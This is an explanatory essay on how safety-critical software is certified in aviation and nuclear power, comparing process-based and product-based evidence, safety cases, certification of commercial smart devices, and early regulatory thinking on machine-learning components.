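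People on the manufacturer's payroll do much of this checking. Under *delegation*, a regulator lets the applicant's own staff, or another approved party, make findings on its behalf. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) traces the American practice to the 1920s, when Congress first authorised it. The manufacturer usually nominates engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience. The FAA vets, trains and supervises them, while the manufacturer continues to pay their salaries. These *designated engineering representatives* oversee tests and check designs and calculations, often for aircraft they are working on themselves. For software, the FAA's 2018 guidelines allow an authorised designee to conduct desk and on-site reviews and to approve the version used in certification tests.

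Officially, the FAA keeps the most important work for itself, including writing the rules and making the final decision. But Downer cites a 1989 review of Boeing's 747-400 that found FAA staff did not know the plane's flight management system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. In its branches for advanced computer systems, the FAA had delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per member of certification staff in the FAA's two main branches rose from about three to 11. By 1993, according to the GAO, designees were doing 90% to 95% of all regulatory activities.

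Delegation saves the FAA money, but its defenders put more weight on the fact that an engineer who has worked on a system for years knows things about it that an outside inspector could not learn from documents. A former aviation engineer told Downer that the alternative would be a government organisation parallel to the existing manufacturers. The FAA now delegates to large manufacturers such as Boeing as organisations, so the company manages the employees who act for the FAA.

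The obvious objection is that designees answer to both the manufacturer and the FAA. In a 1994 exposé, Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith complained that the FAA relied on an "honor system". Official reviews have mostly dismissed the concern because crashes also hurt manufacturers. The usual example is the DC-10. After several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A company whose future depends on a new aircraft is under heavy commercial pressure, and if self-interest were enough to keep aircraft safe, certification would be unnecessary. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX revived the debate, and *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026) describes how oversight moves into industry when innovation outpaces regulators' knowledge.

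### Assessing the people instead of the machine

Downer argues that more money would not solve the regulator's problem, because even a simple test depends on expert judgement. To see whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers fire birds into it at 200 knots. Critics want 250 knots, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replies that a faster bird would stress the blades less, because each blade would cut off a smaller slice of it. The pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved this. An aircraft involves thousands of such judgements, and the people who build it are best placed to make them.

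In Downer's account, the FAA cannot fully assess the aircraft, so it assesses whether the engineers are competent and honest. FAA staff know enough to talk to the specialists, and through the designees they hear which engineers are careful and which designs worry people. Regulators elsewhere describe doing the same. One from Britain's Ministry of Defence said that a single company could contain teams fit for safety-critical work and others that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine".

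Downer's evidence that the FAA works this way is suggestive, though some of it has other explanations. In 1998 the National Research Council advised the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations rather than look for problems in particular designs. Downer also cites a GAO review of the training records of 90 certification engineers, which found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken management courses. This finding fits his theory, but it could equally mean that the FAA neglected technical training.

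If Downer is right, a signed review in a DO-178C file is valuable mainly because the FAA has reason to trust whoever signed it. Relying on trust would also make the system hard for outsiders to check, since reputation and gossip leave few records. Downer thinks the FAA should be more open about this reliance, although he concedes that privacy lets experts discuss awkward trade-offs frankly.

### Stable designs and long service

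None of this explains why airliners are as safe as their certificates imply. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer argues that tests and calculations cannot justify a prediction of one failure in a billion hours, yet the service records of most modern airliners confirm such predictions. He explains this by the fact that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years, and regulators are in effect predicting that the next version will perform like the last. Manufacturers also learn from each accident. After the loss of two De Havilland Comets in the 1950s, investigators found that the rectangular windows caused cracks at their corners, which pressure tests had missed. Manufacturers have used rounded windows ever since.

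Downer's counter-example is Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. One crash is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. At 95% confidence, it could be anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million. But Downer cites an estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. That is a risk of roughly one in ten million per flight, so Concorde looks worse even at the low end of its range.

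The FAA's rules for reusing software fit Downer's explanation. A company reusing approved software must review its service history, resolve any safety problems, and analyse what any changes to the code could affect. The explanation is weakest in its idea of a stable design. Downer counts computerised flight controls and composite materials as cautious steps because military aircraft had used both for decades, but he acknowledges research in which many engineers described composites as a radical change. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he accepts that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". He concludes that safety depends partly on a company culture that no auditor can fully enforce, and he reads the door-plug accident as a sign that Boeing's culture had weakened.

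### How defenders of the standards answer

Defenders can point out that a DO-178C file contains evidence about the software as well as evidence of effort. Test results and coverage data come from the software, and reviewers read the code. Defenders can also accept that the file does not measure a failure rate, and argue that certification never needed that measurement.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini offer a theory of why. Let *p* be the probability of fault-freeness, and let *q* be the chance that the software fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. The probability of completing *n* flights without a failure is

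*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as the flights add up. If the development record justifies 99% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail dangerously. A failure rate alone would have to be about one in a billion per flight to give the same assurance over ten million flights.

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and flying experience helps provide it. Under the theory's worst-case assumptions, a forecast requires a past run of failure-free flights about a tenth as long as the period it covers. A thousand failure-free test flights would support a forecast for about 10,000 more. That is far short of an aircraft type's lifetime, but it may cover the first months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support a longer forecast,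 and so on.

This gives service experience a large role, as Downer does. The theory and Downer's view differ on a radically new design with an impeccable development record. Under the theory, that record could justify a high *p* before the aircraft has carried a passenger. Downer would still expect trouble, because the engineers have not yet seen the failures that would show them what their tests missed.

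The theory depends on the value of *p*, which the researchers who proposed it did not claim to know. They suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have caught. They also suggested counting the certified systems that had never shown such a failure, and acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses. Data on faults in certified code would be a more direct check. Other industries have a similar gap. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 218 studies and found that most of the proposed approaches to safety evidence had not been validated in realistic settings.

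## The objection that evidence must come from the product

Data on faults in certified code are scarce, so some software engineers conclude that compliance with a standard such as DO-178C is poor evidence of safety, and that developers should have to show what the finished program will do.

A US National Research Council committee led by the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson raised this objection in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a program is dependable. A factory that makes a million identical bolts can test a sample, work out how reliable its process is, and infer the quality of the rest. A software team rarely makes the same thing twice, so it has no such sample. Testing also reveals less about a program than about a physical object. A beam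 that holds one tonne and three tonnes will hold two, but a program that gives the right answer for inputs of one and three may crash on two.

The committee asked for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. An explicit claim states which property the system will have, how confident users can be in it, and which assumptions about the system's surroundings it depends on. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket, but its assumptions did not hold when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, and the Ariane 5 rocket was lost. The evidence must connect tests and analyses of the particular program to the claim, in an argument that costs at most a tenth as much to review as to construct. Expertise matters because developers may use any method they like, provided they can produce the evidence. The committee admitted that the standard was demanding and that some systems might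 be impossible to build to it with existing technology.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, called the usual approach indirect because it rests the case for a program on the practices its developers followed. That case is only as strong as the evidence that those practices work, and Jackson thought there was very little. American road safety researchers can consult records of about 40,000 fatal accidents a year to see which features make a car dangerous, but no agency kept comparable records for software. He considered even the aviation standard's strictest coverage criterion extremely costly and of unproven benefit.

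One of Jackson's examples is an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software was supposed to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, and the written requirement was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned, so the wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Jackson suggests that if the requirement had referred to being on the ground, someone might have asked whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of that.

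Jackson also cites an analysis of fatal accidents attributed to software, in which coding errors were a cause in only 3% of cases. Direct evidence therefore has to cover more than the code. For a radiotherapy machine, he wants a claim about the dose the patient receives, which depends on the hardware and the operator as well as the software.

### Baby walkers, pacemakers and integrity levels

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, imagine a regulator who certifies baby walkers the way others certify software, by evaluating the manufacturer's development process, list of materials, test plan and test results. Real regulators publish tests designed for baby walkers and run them independently, including one that measures the force needed to tip a walker that has hit an obstacle. For pacemakers, however, regulators rely on generic software development standards.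 Wassyng and his co-authors compare this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. They argue that a good process gives at best a statistical guarantee over everything a company makes, not a guarantee about an individual patient's pacemaker.

The murder analogy is weaker than it sounds, since courts convict on circumstantial evidence when there is enough of it. The baby walker is also an easier case than software, as Wassyng and colleagues partly concede. Engineers have not agreed on which measurements would show that a program is dependable, which is one reason regulators turned to process. Product tests can also miss the hazard. The early tipping tests could not have predicted whether a baby would fall down the stairs, so regulators had to add others.

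Proponents of this objection find their best evidence that regulators can examine software directly at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. In 1988 Canadian regulators were unsure whether to license its software-controlled shutdown system. On expert advice they demanded mathematical proofs that the code met its requirements, and received more than twenty large binders of them. The proofs were feasible partly because the designers had kept the shutdown system separate from the much larger control system. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) reports that the shutdown software had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control software about half a million.

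Other industries use *integrity levels*, the counterparts of the aviation standard's levels A to E. Under the general industrial standard IEC 61508, a system at the highest level that runs continuously should fail dangerously no more than once in a hundred million hours. The standard sets out development techniques for each level. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly of the University of York object that developers and assessors simply accept that software made with those techniques is safe enough, often with no way to check before or after it enters service.

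Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call this a "large inductive gap". They report that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. At the highest level, the techniques therefore have to justify a failure rate at least 10,000 times lower than testing can demonstrate. They also quote an earlier assessment by McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels produce lower failure rates, although he did not consider his assessment conclusive. A software team that has followed every technique can tell the engineers building the whole system only that it did so, not whether a particular hazard is gone.

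### A safety case for an infusion pump

The critics' remedy is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a marked shift in Europe from compliance with prescribed rules towards arguments of this kind, constructed by the developer or operator.

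The writer starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Researchers at York draw the result as a diagram in *goal structuring notation*, which also shows the assumptions. For a dangerous software failure, Weaver and colleagues allow three kinds of argument: that the failure cannot occur, that it is rare enough, or that something detects it and prevents harm.

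Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, are one of the few products for which an American regulator has asked for such a case. The FDA did so in response to a growing number of adverse events, according to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014). Wassyng, Singh and colleagues see the request as a move away from certification based mainly on process.

Suppose a company claims that its pump will not give a patient on a hospital ward over 10% more of a drug than the doctor prescribed. A much simplified case might contain these claims:

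| Claim | Evidence from the product | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software never runs the motor too fast | Analysis of every path through the code | Which version the analyst examined, and with what tool |
| If the motor does run too fast, a separate flow sensor stops it in time | Tests on real pumps with the motor forced to race | Who ran the tests, and whether they reported every failure |
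| Nurses notice a mistyped rate before starting the pump | Trials with nurses using the real keypad and screen | How the company chose and trained the nurses |
| Pumps on sale contain the software that the company analysed | Version checks on a sample of pumps | Build, release and installation records |

If the code is too complicated for the analysis to settle the first claim, the company can argue that the failure is rare. It could run 100 pumps for 300 hours each, or about 12 days. If no motor runs too fast in those 30,000 hours, the rule of three gives a rate of at most one in 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence. If the sensor then stops the motor in all of 300 forced tests, the same rule gives a sensor failure rate of at most one in 100, also with 95% confidence. Together the two results imply at most one such overdose in a million hours, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.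 This assumes that whatever makes the motor run too fast does not also disable the sensor. The company would have to argue for that from the design, for instance by showing that the motor and sensor share no power supply or software.

The last claim in the table depends mostly on process evidence, because a company can't open every pump it sells. The National Research Council committee gave this kind of claim as its example of where a case must rely on process. Jackson mentions an electronic voting system that officials certified in 2003, but a different version ended up in the voting booths.

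A full case would also need to argue that the list of hazards is complete and state what the company has assumed. If nobody can justify an assumption, the company warns the buyer instead, for example that the pump may fail under water.

### The records behind a test result

Habli and colleagues favour product-based arguments, but they point out that weak process assurance can undermine product evidence that looks strong. They would attach a separate argument to each important set of tests, covering whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether the tests addressed every safety requirement, and whether they ran on the final code and the real hardware. Mathematical proofs need similar support, because the specialists who write them can make mistakes.

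Uncertainty about which version was tested can greatly weaken a clean result. Suppose a tool that gives no false alarms would miss a fault in the pump's motor control only one time in 100. A clean result would then multiply the odds that the fault is absent by 100. But if there is a one in ten chance that the analyst ran the tool on an earlier version, written before the fault was introduced, the chance of a clean result when the pump on sale is faulty rises from 1% to about 11%, and the factor falls to about nine. Even a perfect tool could only raise it to ten, so better version records would help more than a better tool.

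This reply shows that the company needs good records of how it obtained each result. York's researchers would require more rigorous records the more the safety case depends on the result. The reply does not justify integrity levels, because it gives no reason to think that following a list of techniques removes a hazard that no test or analysis addressed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led that inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

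Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included the fire hazard from a hot-air duct close to the fuel system, the most likely cause of the accident. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read them carefully either, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

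Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which was a poor argument even if a long service record can be evidence of safety. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling in the air, and the permanent equipment for that dated from about 1989, so the first 20 years of service were little guide to the danger.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes similar faults in military safety cases generally, including documents padded to justify invoices and consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Auditors tended to check how the case had been produced rather than whether it was right. Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them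 in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. The cases were to be short, proportionate and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reported in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

The Nimrod safety case was an argument about a particular aircraft, as the critics of process standards wanted, and it failed because people neither finished the analysis nor read it. Its failure does not show that a prescribed process would have worked better, but it does show that a safety case needs the same scrutiny as any other record. Supporters of safety cases also have their own problem with evidence, because they have justified the method by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases*. Jackson and the York group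 would not accept such arguments in defence of a list of prescribed techniques.

### Where the two sides still differ

Few people now argue for only one kind of evidence. Jackson writes that certification based entirely on the product makes no more sense than certification based entirely on process. He accepts that burdensome processes seem to go with more dependable software, perhaps because strict companies attract careful people, an explanation close to Downer's view of aviation. In 2010 Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford suggested that certifiers could judge the program and an agreed set of documents while ignoring the quality of the process the company followed. A year later, Bender and colleagues, including all three, advocated a "middle ground" that uses all the available evidence.

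People still disagree about who should choose the evidence. A developer writing a safety case can tailor the evidence to the product, but may overlook something a standard would have required. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both those who build safety cases while ignoring the experience contained in standards and those who think compliance is enough.

The harder disagreement is about what a process record can support on its own. Suppose the pump contains a module too complicated to analyse fully, and the tests cover only part of what it can do. A defender of process standards would say that disciplined, independently checked development gives some confidence in the untested part. The York researchers would consider the claim about that part unsupported, however good the records were, and would expect the company to simplify the module, add a safeguard such as the flow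 sensor, or tell the regulator about the gap.

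## Nuclear power: production records plus independent examination

If that module were in a reactor's safety system, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would want both good development records and an outside examination of the finished software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to look for both. *Production excellence* means that the maker specified, designed, built and tested the system to a high standard. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks on the final version by people independent of the supplier, preferably using methods the supplier did not use.

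The assessors' methods should differ from the maker's. Suppose the maker's analysis tool misses one fault in ten. An assessor who runs the same tool will miss the same faults. If the assessor instead uses a different tool that also misses one in ten, and its misses are independent of the first tool's, only about one fault in 100 will escape both. Examining the product itself also gives some protection against false production records, like those at the French forge Le Creusot.

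ONR may ask for less of one kind of evidence when the other is unusually strong, but both have to be sound. If the outside checks reveal a significant number of faults, the company must correct them, review its production process to see whether similar errors arose elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

Even with both kinds of evidence, ONR thinks nobody can currently justify a claim that a single computer-based safety system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to add a second system. For the most important safety functions, ONR wants at least one of the systems to work without a computer. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 demands, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in 100 million. In the experiment with 27 versions of one program, failures were not independent, but independence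 is easier to defend when one of the systems has no software.

### Bought-in sensors and controllers

The hardest cases are often *smart devices*, which are components such as sensors, relays and controllers that contain a microprocessor and do one limited job. The buyer can adjust a few settings, such as an alarm threshold, but cannot change what the device does. The maker has usually designed it for general industry and treats its firmware (built-in software) as a trade secret. Nuclear companies buy few of these devices, so they have little bargaining power.

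British licensees, the companies licensed to run nuclear sites, judge production excellence against IEC 61508, the industrial standard whose integrity levels the York researchers criticised. The level required depends on the device's safety class. *Challenges of licensing COTS digital components* (Bowell, 2019) sets out ONR's requirements for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices. Every device needs tests on a sample unit, tests after installation, an analysis of how its hardware could fail, a maintenance plan, and evidence about its previous use and its maker's record. The other independent checks depend on the safety class and on whether the assessors can get the source code.

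| Safety class | Acceptable failures | With the source code | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 demands | Consider code analysis and statistical testing | Consider statistical testing |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Code analysis, plus statistical testing if the effort is reasonable | Statistical testing |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for the strictest claims | Code analysis, statistical testing, independent certification, an independent safety assessment and a review of the software tools | No alternative listed |

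Code analysis can be *static* (examining the program without running it) or *dynamic* (watching it run). *Statistical testing* uses thousands of cases drawn at random from the conditions the device will meet in service.

ONR's 2023 guidance treats such lists as examples and puts more pressure on licensees to obtain the code. At Class 3, ONR expects licensees to analyse the code if they can get it, and to do a broader range of other tests if they can't. At Class 2, they may use statistical testing once all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed.

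If a device passes 459 tests without a failure, the buyer can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 100, by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs. So at Class 2, a maker can keep its code secret and the buyer can still check the claimed failure rate directly. The maker must still open its development records, because the tests replace only the code analysis.

Few makers of general industrial equipment will have followed IEC 61508 in every detail. Where the assessors find a gap, someone has to apply a *compensating measure* aimed at it. *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device* (Guerra, Butler and George) gives several examples. If the maker never showed that its tests covered all the requirements, it must link each requirement to a test or justify leaving it untested. If the design documents are missing but the code is available, the licensee can analyse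 the code to work out what it does and confirm that this is what it should do. If the maker does not control its versions formally, it has to start doing so.

A check used to fill a gap in production does not automatically count as an independent check too. A licensee that has used static analysis to make up for missing documents could use static analysis again as a confidence-building measure, but ONR would expect the second analysis to be sufficiently different, for instance by using another tool.

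### Assessing a temperature transmitter

Guerra and her co-authors work for Adelard, a London consultancy that assesses smart devices. Their paper describes a trial on the STZ, a temperature transmitter made by Moore Industries. The STZ reads a temperature sensor and outputs a current of 4 to 20 milliamps to represent the temperature. Hitachi-GE, which was designing reactors for two British sites, had to convince ONR that it had a workable way to assess smart devices, including those in Class 1.

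After agreeing terms for access to its confidential material, Moore Industries spent a few weeks answering the *Emphasis* questionnaire, about 400 questions that a group of British nuclear licensees had developed from IEC 61508. The questions cover quality management and the development of hardware and software, and the maker has to support each answer with evidence. The assessors reviewed the answers and most of the evidence, then spent three days at the company with the people who had developed the device. They found a limited number of gaps, all of which they thought the company could address.

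For the independent checks, the assessors set out four claims:

- the transmitter does everything required of it
- it does nothing unexpected
- its code is free from typical defects
- it performs adequately in adverse conditions.

The second and third are absence claims, and the assessors needed the source code to investigate them. They looked for departures from coding standards and for operations with undefined results. They checked whether the program could run out of working memory and whether two parts of it could corrupt shared data. They also reviewed known bugs in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code. They used different tools from those Moore Industries had used.

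The transmitter also had functions that the plant would not use, including a digital communication link that its maker advised against using during safety work. The assessors applied their most rigorous methods to the core measuring functions. That was reasonable only if the other functions could not interfere with the core ones, so the assessors also analysed the code for interference. For one fairly complicated function, they wrote a mathematical specification and proved that the code met it.

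They then tested a real transmitter with simulated sensors. They broke a sensor wire to see whether the output went to its set failure value, cut the power to see whether the device kept its settings, and fed it inputs far outside its range.

Guerra and colleagues reported no technical "showstoppers", but the assessors took each check only far enough to show that it was feasible, so the results do not show that the transmitter is fit for a reactor. Moore Industries was also an unusually good subject because it already knew how nuclear assessments worked. Guerra and colleagues write that the assessment would have been impossible without the company's cooperation.

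Statistical testing would be practical for a device like this, although the trial did not include it. Suppose the transmitter has to report a dangerous rise in temperature, and one failure in 1,000 such demands is acceptable. The testers would simulate about 4,600 temperature rises, varied as real ones are likely to vary. At one minute each, the tests would take just over three days, and if none failed, the testers could claim the required rate with 99% confidence. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the strictest ONR accepts, would require about 46,000 tests over 32 days.

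The result depends on how well the simulated rises match the real ones. ONR therefore accepts statistical testing only where people know how the finished system will operate, including during sudden changes. A manufacturer that sells the same transmitter to breweries and refineries does not usually know this about a reactor, and ONR notes that manufacturers generally do no formal statistical testing.

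### The American route

American rules put more weight on the process. Appendix B of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations sets quality assurance requirements for everyone who designs or supplies safety equipment for a reactor. Before installing a part, a plant must have documents on site showing that the part meets its specification. The plant must also periodically assess how well its suppliers control quality.

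When a plant applies to install a new digital safety system, NRC staff review how the system was developed instead of independently reviewing its design. An early draft of NRC's *Licensing Process*, since revised, explains that they judge whether the development process was good enough to produce suitable software. They then sample the records to check that the company followed that process, much as the FAA does for aircraft.

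Many suppliers do not work to Appendix B. Sohn, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Integrity Level (SIL) and Commercial Grade Dedication (CGD) perspectives*, report that an increasing number have given it up because too few new plants are being built and orders for parts are too infrequent. A plant can still buy an ordinary industrial part and put it through *commercial-grade dedication*. The buyer, or a company acting for it, identifies the part's critical characteristics and verifies each one. If all are satisfactory, the NRC treats the part as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

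The same draft describes a problem with software. Dedication is allowed only if the buyer can verify every critical characteristic, and some characteristics of software cannot be verified. Read strictly, the rule excluded all commercial software, even though some of it was highly reliable. NRC staff therefore decided that a high-quality development process was itself a critical characteristic, which a buyer could verify by auditing the maker. This made dedication possible, but buyers then relied on evidence about the process in place of evidence about product properties that nobody could check.

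Buyers now have a cheaper way to verify the process. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (Regulatory Guide 1.250, 2022) endorses NEI 17-06, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC issued the final guide that November (Federal Register, 2022). The method covers *dependability*, the group of characteristics most affected by how the maker developed the product. The buyer can rely on an accredited body's certification that the device meets a given integrity level of IEC 61508 instead of auditing the maker.

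The NRC attached several conditions. A recognised national body must accredit the certifier. Someone from the nuclear industry must observe either that accreditation or a certification in progress, and repeat the observation every three years. The buyer must check each certificate with the body that issued it, in case it has expired or is a forgery. Buyers can share the work of assessing a certifier, but each remains responsible for the result.

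An American buyer of a certified transmitter would still have to verify its physical characteristics and its performance, such as accuracy and response time, but would not need to see the source code. A British buyer proposing the same transmitter for Class 1 would have to arrange an independent analysis of that code.

*Draft Regulatory Guide 1.250, Revision 0* (2022), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supported the new method but pointed out that a certificate covers an individual device. A reactor's protection system has several separate divisions, which must not all fail for the same reason. The committee wanted applicants to confirm that certified devices could work within such a design, for example with an external timer that detects when a processor has silently locked up.

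### What a certificate shows

A certificate usually names the device, its version, the standard and the level achieved. *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, by the Adelard consultants Guerra and Hinde, examines what a buyer of embedded digital devices (EDDs) can conclude from a certificate. The accompanying report summarises the certifier's work and conclusions, but typically does not describe the maker's development process, the tests the maker ran or how the certifier reached its verdict. Without those details, the buyer has to trust that both the maker and the certifier were thorough.

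Adelard has found significant weaknesses in how makers developed some systems that were already certified to level 3, the second highest. Rosemount, which makes pressure and temperature transmitters, described Adelard's assessment as one of the most rigorous audits it had experienced. Guerra and Hinde say makers of certified devices typically tell them the same. Adelard sells these assessments, so it has an interest in concluding that certificates are not enough.

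ONR has no such interest and takes a similar view. Bowell called a certificate without supporting detail or evidence "close to useless". He listed failings ONR had seen. Some certifiers had applied only the parts of IEC 61508 that exclude software. Others had assessed one model and listed a whole range, or checked that documents existed without reading them. In some cases, the maker's quality certificate covered its sales department but not its developers. Bowell still thought certification was useful if the licensee and ONR could read a detailed report of the evidence.

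Guerra and Hinde also object that a certificate takes no account of the program's size. They use a result about how reliable software becomes as engineers repair it. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults, and engineers correct each one as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance e^(−λ*T*) of remaining after *T* hours, so on average it contributes λe^(−λ*T*) to the failure rate. That contribution peaks at 1/(e*T*), when λ = 1/*T*. All *N* faults together therefore contribute at most *N*/(e*T*), and the average time between failures should be at least e*T*/*N*.

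After 10,000 hours of use, a program that started with ten faults should average at least 2,700 hours between failures. If a program ten times as long had ten times as many faults, that minimum would be 270 hours. Both programs could still receive the same certificate, because the checking techniques that IEC 61508 requires do not depend on the length of the code.

The industry's best reply comes from operating experience. NEI (2021) cites a review by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, of software platforms built to level 3. The review covered over 1.6 billion hours of operation and found no evidence that a software fault had made several units fail at once. By the rule of three, the rate of such failures is below about two per billion hours, with 95% confidence.

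This is much more evidence than most process standards have. NEI concluded from the research that certified equipment achieves its reliability targets. But the figure pools several platforms, so it could mask a poor one, and it depends on users having noticed and reported failures. There was also no comparison with uncertified platforms, so it is unclear how much of the good record is due to the standard. The platforms may have done well because they were mature products with many users.

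### Cost, reluctant suppliers and scarce specialists

The British method takes a lot of work for a component that a plant may buy in small numbers. In an early draft of its method, the American industry gave lower cost as a reason for relying on certificates (NEI, 2017). ONR limits the work by matching it to the risk. A Class 3 device may need no code analysis. For a low-risk component, Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, accepts that information from an accredited test house can support the case if the licensee checks the evidence behind that information.

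Some suppliers may refuse to take part. Parkes notes that licensees often have to sign confidentiality agreements before a maker will let their assessors see its evidence. These agreements address the fear of leaks, but they don't give the maker a commercial reason to spend weeks on a questionnaire for a handful of sales. If a supplier refuses, the licensee can test a Class 2 device without the code, but at Class 1 it may have to find another supplier. Analogue replacements are increasingly hard to obtain, so a strict rule could keep an old instrument in service for longer.

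According to the NRC, a proper review of a digital device also needs people who understand its design, its programming and the system it will join, and different reviewers can reach different results. British licensees save some effort by sharing a database of completed assessments. But an assessment for general use cannot show that a device suits a particular job, so each licensee still has to assess that itself. Rousse (2025), in *COTS computer-based devices*, calls qualifying these devices an "ongoing and important challenge" for British licensees.

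In the United States, the quality assurance rules may become less demanding. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Power Magazine describes the resulting proposal as a package of 17 measures, including changes to quality assurance. The package would add an appendix of "streamlined" quality criteria, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. It was not yet in force in late October 2026, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

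### Components that use machine learning

An assessor can compare a temperature transmitter's code with its specification, but a component that uses machine learning gets much of its behaviour from training data. ONR commissioned two reports on the subject from Adelard, which completed both in March 2026. The reports contain Adelard's recommendations and are not ONR policy.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why the usual evidence is hard to get. Developers generally do not write a full specification of what an AI system should do, so testers have no complete standard to test against. Nor can anyone easily follow how the system reaches a decision. These gaps weaken both parts of ONR's method. The maker cannot trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and an assessor who analyses the code finds out how the program runs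 the model but little about what the model has learned.

Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to assess, because the assessor would have to show that every possible change in their behaviour was safe. Adelard considers that infeasible in most cases, so the report mainly covers systems that stop learning before installation.

Adelard also expects ordinary bought-in products to contain more and more code written by language models. This complicates an assessment of production excellence that relies partly on the skill and training of the maker's programmers. It is less of a problem for the independent checks, because an analysis tool can examine code the same way whoever wrote it.

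Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) advises the industry to start with uses that cannot affect safety functions, such as predicting when a part will need maintenance, and then move to systems that a conventional monitor can overrule. For these systems, the licensee has to show only that the monitor will catch any dangerous output, not that the model never gives one. This works poorly for answers that are plausible but wrong, which both the monitor and a human operator may miss. In a 2024 joint paper, regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada proposed sorting uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious its failure would be.

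Adelard judges that standards for machine learning are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, and that the British nuclear industry is at an early stage of the first phase of preparation. Adelard expects the first low-risk systems in one to five years and more critical ones in three to ten. It also suggests that ONR consider replacing production excellence and independent confidence-building with more detailed claims about a system's properties, each with its own evidence. ONR's guide to the current method is due for a major review in December 2026.

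## How far a good process raises the probability that a fault is absent

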